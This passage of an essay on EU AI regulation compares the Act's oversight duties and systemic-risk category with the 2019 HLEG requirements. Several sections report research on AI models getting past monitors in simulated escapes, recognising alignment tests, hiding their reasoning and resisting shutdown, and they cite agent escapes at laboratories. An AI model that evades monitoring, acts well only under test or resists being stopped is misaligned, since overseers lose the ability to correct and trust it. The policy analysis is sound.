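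This saves a lot of labour but does not remove the difficulty. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of those actions is harmful, and the monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each hour it would raise about 71 real alarms and 7,200 false ones. Around 60 people could check them, but only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Reviewers would be very prone to automation bias, because they could approve every flagged action and almost always be right.

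Time is less of a problem if the company can make the agent wait. It could let agents read files freely but require approval before they transfer money or change security settings. This works as long as someone can identify the dangerous actions in advance and the company accepts the delay.

### Does the system accept correction?

Article 14 presents the stop button as a feature that a provider can simply build in. This is true of most software, which does not resist being shut down. Advanced models, however, might be able to defeat such controls, for instance by hiding what they are doing or by behaving well only when they detect a test. The Code's glossary includes both under "deception".

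AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An important kind of evidence is the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. If an agent writes there that it plans to get around a restriction, a monitor can intervene before the agent acts.

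*Loss of Oversight*, published by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues in May 2026, drew on the literature and 25 expert interviews to conclude that the foundations of this kind of oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention. The accompanying summary, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, mentions more than twenty ways this could happen. For example, developers could adopt designs in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state, leaving no text to read. Developers might not notice the loss, because they do not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

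Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were already weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to AISI, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In simulated escape exercises, recent models also got past a monitor more often if it could see only their actions.

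The researchers had told the models to attempt those escapes, so the results show what the models can do and not what they would choose to do. But an overseer needs to know that a model cannot evade monitoring, or at least that it will not, and the tests make it harder to be sure that it cannot.

The second assurance depends on alignment tests, but a model may suspect that it is being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model suspects the test, although it may still behave the same way in both settings.

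AISI also states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing, show that agents sometimes do not. The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 were also failures of control, in that agents did things their developers had not authorised, but in each case the developer could still shut the model down.

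### Did the HLEG already include the power to stop?

A defender of the 2019 guidelines could reply that they provide for more than a recruiter watching a screen. A human in command can decide not to use a system at all. The requirement for technical robustness calls for a fallback plan, under which a system might switch to simpler rules or ask a person before it continues. ALTAI includes questions about a stop button and about special oversight measures for self-learning or autonomous systems.

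The HLEG did consider control, and its guidelines' rule that less oversight calls for more testing points towards what the Code later required. Green's remedy is also close to the idea of a human in command. He wants agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before they adopt it.

But the HLEG assumed that the person in command can carry out the decision. If the chain's head of personnel cancels the hiring tool, it stops because it has no way to keep running. The HLEG did not ask anyone to check whether a more autonomous system would also stop. A developer could test the stop button on a cooperative model and answer "yes" to the stop-button question without learning how a less cooperative model would respond.

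### Would ordinary controls be enough?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the danger of losing control is exaggerated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They argue that engineers can keep control without reading every output, through methods such as audits, fail-safes, circuit breakers and giving a system access only to what it needs.

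They also expect companies to hand over important tasks gradually. They think a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones, so businesses would have little reason to buy it.

Their case is strongest for controls outside the model. If an agent has no password for the payments system, it cannot send money, whatever its goals are and however well it hides its reasoning. Such a control works without an alert overseer or any insight into the model. The institute's report also gives them some support, since AISI found that existing oversight techniques "largely work well" for the systems of May 2026.

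The argument about gradual trust is weaker because it assumes that failures on small tasks warn people about failures on large ones. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass the small tasks and still fail the large ones. Laboratories also give their agents difficult and sometimes dangerous tasks during development, before customers decide how far to trust the agents.

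The escapes of 2026, which came after the essay, can support either side. Both laboratories had strong reasons to contain their agents and still failed, but a sceptic can answer that these were security failures that better security would fix. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, disagrees. She notes that laboratories moved quickly to lock their systems down, but argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what the models can do.

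The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring and controlling a model's actions, for instance by blocking or reversing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If it is, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that developers don't need to understand a model's goals. Otherwise, developers will need much better evidence about the model itself before they release it.

### What oversight duties presuppose

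Each ability that Article 14 gives an overseer depends on the model meeting a certain condition. An ordinary hiring tool meets these conditions so easily that nobody would think to write them down.

| What the overseer does | What has to be true of the model |
|---|---|
| Watches for anomalies | It does not behave well only while someone is watching |
| Interprets the output | The reasons it gives reflect how it reached the result |
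| Overrides a decision | The decision has not already taken effect |
| Presses the stop button | It cannot block the command or continue running elsewhere |

The software firm and the supermarket chain cannot establish most of this themselves, but the laboratory can, and Article 55 and the Code require it to. Article 14 covers the period when a system is in use, whereas AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building the models.

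Oversight duties cover harm from using a correctable system badly. They do not make a model correctable, and neither would training recruiters. A chain could comply fully with Article 14 while recruiting with a model that the laboratory that developed it could not reliably shut down.

The 2019 requirements do help with one form of loss of control, in which people stop using powers they still have. Suppose a company's recruiters have relied on an AI tool for so long that none of them can sort 10,000 applications by hand. In the busiest month of the year, nobody dares to switch the tool off, although the tool does nothing to prevent it. The same dependence across many hospitals, banks or ministries could leave a society unable in practice to switch off a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines loss of control widely enough to include this, but the sources it names for that risk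 all concern the model's own behaviour. The High-Level Expert Group's questions about over-reliance and loss of skills address the problem more directly.

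## Could a longer list of properties have done the same work?

The HLEG's list was voluntary and companies checked their own answers, so it could hardly have stopped a dangerous model. Lawmakers could have corrected these weaknesses of enforcement without defining a new kind of risk. To test the list itself, suppose that the seven requirements were binding, that they applied to the laboratory that trained a model as well as to its customers, and that an independent expert with full access checked every answer. The list would still be inadequate if a model could pass and endanger society.

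### Five hazards against seven requirements

The Code requires every signatory to assess biological misuse, cyber offence, loss of control and mass manipulation, but not correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once or fail the same people.

| Hazard | Requirements that touch it | What an assessor would check | Could a model pass and still carry the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Technical robustness and safety | Whether the developer considered malicious use and tested its safeguards | Yes; accurate answers about biology count in its favour but also help an attacker |
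| Cyber offence | Technical robustness and safety | Whether outsiders can hack the model | Yes; a well-protected model can be very good at attacking others |
| Loss of control | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety | Stop button, fallback plan, trained overseers | Yes, if it cooperates during the check but not afterwards |
| Correlated failure | Technical robustness and safety; fairness; societal well-being | One product's error rates, overall and for each group | Yes; every product can pass on its own |
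| Mass manipulation | Human agency and oversight; transparency; societal well-being | Whether people know they are dealing with AI, and whether the developer considered effects on democracy | Yes, although the list comes closest here |

The technical robustness requirement mostly covers attacks on the model, whereas the Code's cyber offence risk covers attacks that the model could help someone carry out. A strict assessor could still use ALTAI's question about malicious use to investigate the second kind, and might find that the model can break into hospital software. But the requirement does not specify what level of hacking ability is unacceptable.

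The assessor examines one product at a time and so misses correlated failures, such as those in the earlier example of ten employers that share a model.

The list does better on manipulation, since it covers people's ability to make their own decisions, openness about AI and effects on democracy. But at a large scale, even a slant that is hard to detect can change many votes. Suppose 20 million voters ask a chatbot about an election, and a slight slant in its answers changes the votes of 0.5% of them, or 100,000 people. If voters were about evenly split, a study would need roughly 80,000 people who had used the chatbot and 80,000 who had not to distinguish such a small effect from chance. An assessor who read a few hundred conversations would probably find nothing wrong.

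### Arguments for a new category

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that a general-purpose model can be dangerous before anyone has used it. The model underneath a hiring tool, for example, may pose systemic risks while it is still in training, as it acquires abilities that could help it deceive people or get around safety measures. Someone could also steal the model, or the laboratory could use it internally for a long time to speed up its research. The HLEG's 2019 pilot list, quoted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, "will need to be tailored to the specific use case", but a model in training does not have one.

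This is a good reason to start assessing models earlier, but a weaker objection to using a list of properties, because an assessor can test whether a model resists correction as early in training as they can test its hacking ability.

The argument that some harm comes from a model working well is harder to answer. Most of the HLEG's requirements treat harm as a sign of a fault in the system, such as inaccuracy, bias, opacity or poor security. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may have none of these faults. It answers the question correctly, as it would for a vaccine researcher, and making it more accurate would make it more dangerous.

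Lawmakers could have added a requirement that models refuse dangerous requests, but how reliably a model needs to refuse depends on how capable it is. Suppose two models each refuse 99% of such requests, and 1,000 attackers try each model once. Each model then helps ten attackers. If the weaker model's help raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points and the stronger model's by 5 points, the expected number of additional successful attacks is 0.001 for the weaker model and 0.5 for the stronger one, a 500-fold difference despite identical refusal rates.

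Another argument is that some harms become visible only when added up across many users or products. ALLAI's *Trustworthiness of GPAI* (2024) describes large models as possible "singular points of failure" for countless applications, and raises the same concern about the few datasets on which many researchers rely. ALLAI is a Dutch organisation founded by members of the HLEG, so it has some stake in the 2019 list, but the list covers this danger poorly.

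The argument about totals supports a new category, though not necessarily the one in the Act. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) asked the Code's drafters to add "model concentration and homogeneity" as both a systemic risk and a source of such risks. The final Code mentions the concentration of power and the number of a model's users, but does not list homogeneity.

### When must development stop?

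A list of desirable properties does not by itself establish when a model is too dangerous to continue with. A developer whose model does badly on a requirement can keep trying to improve it. The Code, by contrast, requires a provider to define measurable risk tiers in advance and not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

The HLEG also said that a system with no ethically acceptable trade-off should not proceed in that form, which makes this contrast less sharp. ALLAI sees this kind of decision as part of trustworthiness. It wanted the Code to make providers answer what it calls "Question 0", which is whether anyone should develop and deploy the system at all.

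But ALLAI's proposal also shows why a stopping rule needs a threshold. ALLAI wrote that providers should have to decide against further development or deployment, particularly when their system poses a systemic risk. Taken literally, this would stop every model in the Act's systemic-risk category. Under the HLEG's rule, by contrast, a developer never has to stop if it can always find some acceptable trade-off.

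The Code avoids both extremes by treating whether a systemic risk exists and whether it is acceptable as separate questions. But the provider sets the threshold for acceptable risk, so the Code's stopping point could in practice be almost as flexible as the HLEG's.

### How much did the Code keep from 2019?

The High-Level Expert Group on AI combined its list of requirements with thinking about risk. Its *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) was meant to help organisations understand "what risks an AI system might generate" and how to minimise them. The 2019 guidelines also tied safety measures to a system's capabilities.

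The Code also includes many of the HLEG's properties. Appendix 1.3, by Samwald and colleagues, lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 features of a model's design or surroundings. The table matches the seven requirements to the closest entries in that list.

| HLEG requirement | Closest sources in Appendix 1.3 |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Level of human oversight; ability to evade it |
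| Technical robustness and safety | Unreliable performance; safeguards that attackers can remove; poor security of infrastructure |
| Privacy and data governance | None, although privacy is an example of a risk in Appendix 1.1 |
| Transparency | Poor explainability or transparency; a tendency to obscure sources of information |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Discriminatory bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Vulnerability of the social or ecological environment |
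| Accountability | None; the Code covers it through reporting and assigned responsibilities |

A supporter of the 2019 approach could argue that the drafters only had to extend this list. Several of the propensities in Appendix 1.3 would fit easily, because they are faults in much the same sense as bias. "Misalignment with human intent", for example, could have become an eighth requirement called alignment.

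The capabilities fit less well on such a list. Long-term planning, using tools and learning new tasks are potential sources of systemic risk, but customers also pay for them. Telling a developer to remove planning, as lawmakers can with bias, would make little sense. Lawmakers would have to say how much planning is safe, in combination with which other abilities and safeguards.

Some entries describe the world around the model rather than the model itself. One is the "offence-defence balance", which includes the number, capability and motivation of malicious actors who might misuse the model. If hospitals stopped installing security updates, a model that could exploit the old flaws would become more dangerous without changing. A list of the model's properties, however long, would miss this unless the assessor also studied the model's surroundings.

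### The longer list that Parliament drafted

Lawmakers once drafted a longer list for models. Parliament's Article 28b, as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), would have required developers to maintain "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout a foundation model's life. A model is interpretable if people can understand how it reaches its results. Developers would also have had to meet duties on data and energy efficiency and keep technical documentation for ten years.

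Article 28b dealt with several weaknesses of the HLEG's list. It was meant to be binding, it applied to the companies that develop models, and it did not depend on an intended use. It also named corrigibility, one of the concepts Khutsishvili finds missing from the final Act, so it would have addressed loss of control more directly than a stop button does.

But a longer list would not have settled much about the other hazards. High performance does not protect against biological misuse, because a better-performing model can be more dangerous. Cybersecurity protects the model from hackers, but it does not protect hospitals from a hacker who uses the model. "Safety" could cover all five hazards, but only because it is so general. The law would still have needed a definition, a test and a minimum level for each hazard.

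The word "appropriate" left all of this open. Sidley expected technical standards to fill in the details, but the Act's standards for high-risk systems came late, even though the requirements for those systems are better understood. Standards for corrigibility would probably have taken longer, since researchers still disagree about how to test it.

Parliament did not rely on properties alone either. Article 28b also contained a duty to identify and reduce risks, which suggests that Parliament's members did not expect even a longer list to be enough. The article had no threshold, so a small university model would have faced the same basic duties as the most capable commercial one.

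### Would adding "controllability" have been enough?

If lawmakers had added controllability to the seven requirements, a laboratory would have had to show that it could direct, modify and shut down its model, and that a stop command worked in at least 9,999 of 10,000 trials, including trials that the model could not recognise as tests. Controllability would then have been a property in the same sense as accuracy, because an assessor could have measured it without knowing who would use the model or for what purpose.

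A fixed threshold would suit few models, though. If a company runs a million sessions a day and tries to stop each one, a model that just passes would fail to stop about 100 times. This matters little if the model answers questions about parcel deliveries, but a single failure might cause serious harm if the model can break into other companies' servers.

The threshold would therefore have to rise with the model's capabilities, but the requirements could still be a list of properties. Building rules require stronger beams under a library floor than under a bedroom floor because the load is greater, but strength is still a property of the beam. Similarly, a controllability requirement could have a low threshold for weak models and a much higher one for models that can copy themselves or hack computer systems.

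The comparison doesn't extend to finding the load. An engineer can look up the weight of books, but a model's assessor has to work out what the model could do, who might try to misuse it, how much harm would follow and how likely that harm is. These are the steps of the Code's risk analysis, so even if the requirement were still called a property, nobody could say whether a model met it without first assessing the risk.

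Controllability would also leave out most of the hazards in the table. A perfectly controllable model would help a terrorist who controlled it. To cover biological misuse and cyber offence, lawmakers would have to add entries such as "gives no significant help with weapons" and "gives no significant help with large cyberattacks". The resulting list might work as well as the Code's list of specified risks, but only because it would be almost the same list with each risk negated.

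A longer list of properties cannot address correlated failure, because whether one model makes the same mistakes as another depends on both models. A laboratory could fail a requirement for independent errors because a competitor had released a similar model.

### Can a list encourage companies to look away?

Some people distrust checklists because companies can complete them without thinking about the danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the governance of Japan's nuclear industry encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

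In aviation, by contrast, software has to meet a standard called DO-178C, which requires documentation and traceability throughout development, and regulators can audit the results. Kierans and colleagues, who use aviation as an example, argue that these rules helped innovation by making liability more certain. Long lists of requirements can therefore work well when the standards are strict and someone outside the company checks the answers.

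A systemic-risk procedure can also become routine if a laboratory reuses last year's scenarios and copies its old justification into a new report. Researchers had the same worry about Japan's reactors. The Code's outside evaluators and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour are meant to prevent this, but an assessor could apply the same methods to a list of properties.

### A necessary category, poorly made?

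Carey accepts that general-purpose models need regulation but objects to systemic risk as the legal category for it. Carey argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty, making it a permanent part of the law instead of resolving it.

Part of the problem is that regulators have to turn scientific knowledge into rules, and that knowledge can change. Carey borrows an example from European fisheries, where rules on the mesh of fishing nets were intended to let small fish escape. Scientists later questioned whether catching the larger fish was wise, because it removed those most likely to produce large offspring. Knowledge about the harms of general-purpose models is less settled than knowledge about fish was, so lawmakers could easily make a similar mistake.

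The Act's thresholds add to the uncertainty because both the compute figure and the comparison with the most advanced models are based on what earlier models could do. Lawmakers can revise them, but only after the technology has moved on. Carey adds that readers can't tell from either threshold which dangers the law is supposed to prevent.

Carey also objects that the law leaves providers to fill this gap. Companies know their own models best, but they have a stake in how broadly the risks are defined. They also tend to favour risks they can measure technically. Carey sees a sign of this in the Code's third draft, which made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional.

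Carey's article discusses drafts of the Code, and the final version answers some of its criticism. The final Code defines four systemic risks that providers must always consider. It also instructs them to follow the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and to consider current trends in development and adoption when they identify risks. If nobody knows how dangerous the next model will be, a duty to investigate is more useful than a definition that tries to fix the risks in advance. But providers still decide how much risk they will accept, so Carey's criticism of delegation remains convincing on that point.

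It is less clear that a longer list of properties would have given more certainty. Two inspectors can agree on whether a model's weights are encrypted, but they might disagree about whether the model is fair or sufficiently interpretable. ALTAI left even more to companies than the Code does. Carey does not propose a replacement for systemic risk. One partial remedy is to give more duties to the firms that build systems on these models, but Carey acknowledges that this could overburden small companies and disperse responsibility.

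Khutsishvili makes almost the opposite complaint, that the Act's categories are too fixed for a field that keeps changing. Khutsishvili wants lawmakers to treat the categories as provisional and have multidisciplinary monitoring bodies revise them. Both criticisms can be right, because the Act's compute threshold is rigid and its description of the harm is vague. A stable account of the dangers would be better, with a test for dangerous models that the authorities update often.

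ALLAI thinks the Act doesn't account for how general a model is. If two models have the same test scores, the one that adapts better to unfamiliar tasks is harder to assess, because nobody can test it in every situation it might encounter. ALLAI also wanted the rules to cover abilities that emerge unexpectedly. The final Code partly does this by listing the ability to learn new tasks as a source of risk and by requiring tests for emergent properties.

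### What needed a new concept, and what needed less?

Some of the list's failures had simpler remedies than a new category. ALTAI already included a question about malicious use, but nobody had to answer it with evidence. Making the list binding would have changed that. Parliament's Article 4a would have made it only weakly binding, although the text containing the article passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

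Courts can also give a voluntary standard some legal weight. Kierans and colleagues describe an American case from 1932 in which a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats did not carry one. A court could similarly find a laboratory negligent for ignoring a reasonable safety list. This route became less promising in the EU when the proposed AI Liability Directive was abandoned in early 2025. A lawsuit would also come only after the harm, which makes it a poor substitute for prevention when the harm is a pandemic.

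Fixing other failures meant placing the requirement on a different company, one that could meet it. ALLAI points out that the builders of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, transparency and accuracy that can often be met only in the underlying model. Giving these duties to the laboratory that develops the model would not require a new idea of risk.

| What the 2019 list lacked | Example | Smallest change that would help |
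|---|---|---|
| A duty to answer | A laboratory that spends one afternoon on malicious use | Binding force |
| The company able to fix the fault | A bias that the hiring tool inherits from its model | A new addressee |
| A point at which to stop | A powerful agent that sometimes ignores a stop command | A threshold that rises with capability |
| A way to treat ability as a danger | A model that is excellent at finding flaws in software | A new concept of risk from capabilities |
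| A view across products | Ten hiring tools that reject the same people | A new concept, which the Act contains only in part |

No list of applications would cover the danger that someone uses a model to attack hospitals, because nobody sells a model for that purpose. This is an objection to Ebers, who wants the law to regulate applications and would therefore reject the new concept of risk from capabilities.

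Loss of control seems the most novel of the five hazards, yet it could be added to a list of properties more easily than biological misuse or cyber offence. A model that resists correction is faulty by any standard, so the list could include "accepts correction" alongside accuracy and fairness, with a threshold and a duty on the laboratory. Criminals and terrorists misused technology long before AI, but their misuse is harder to list as a property because a model that helps them may be doing exactly what a good model should do for a legitimate user.
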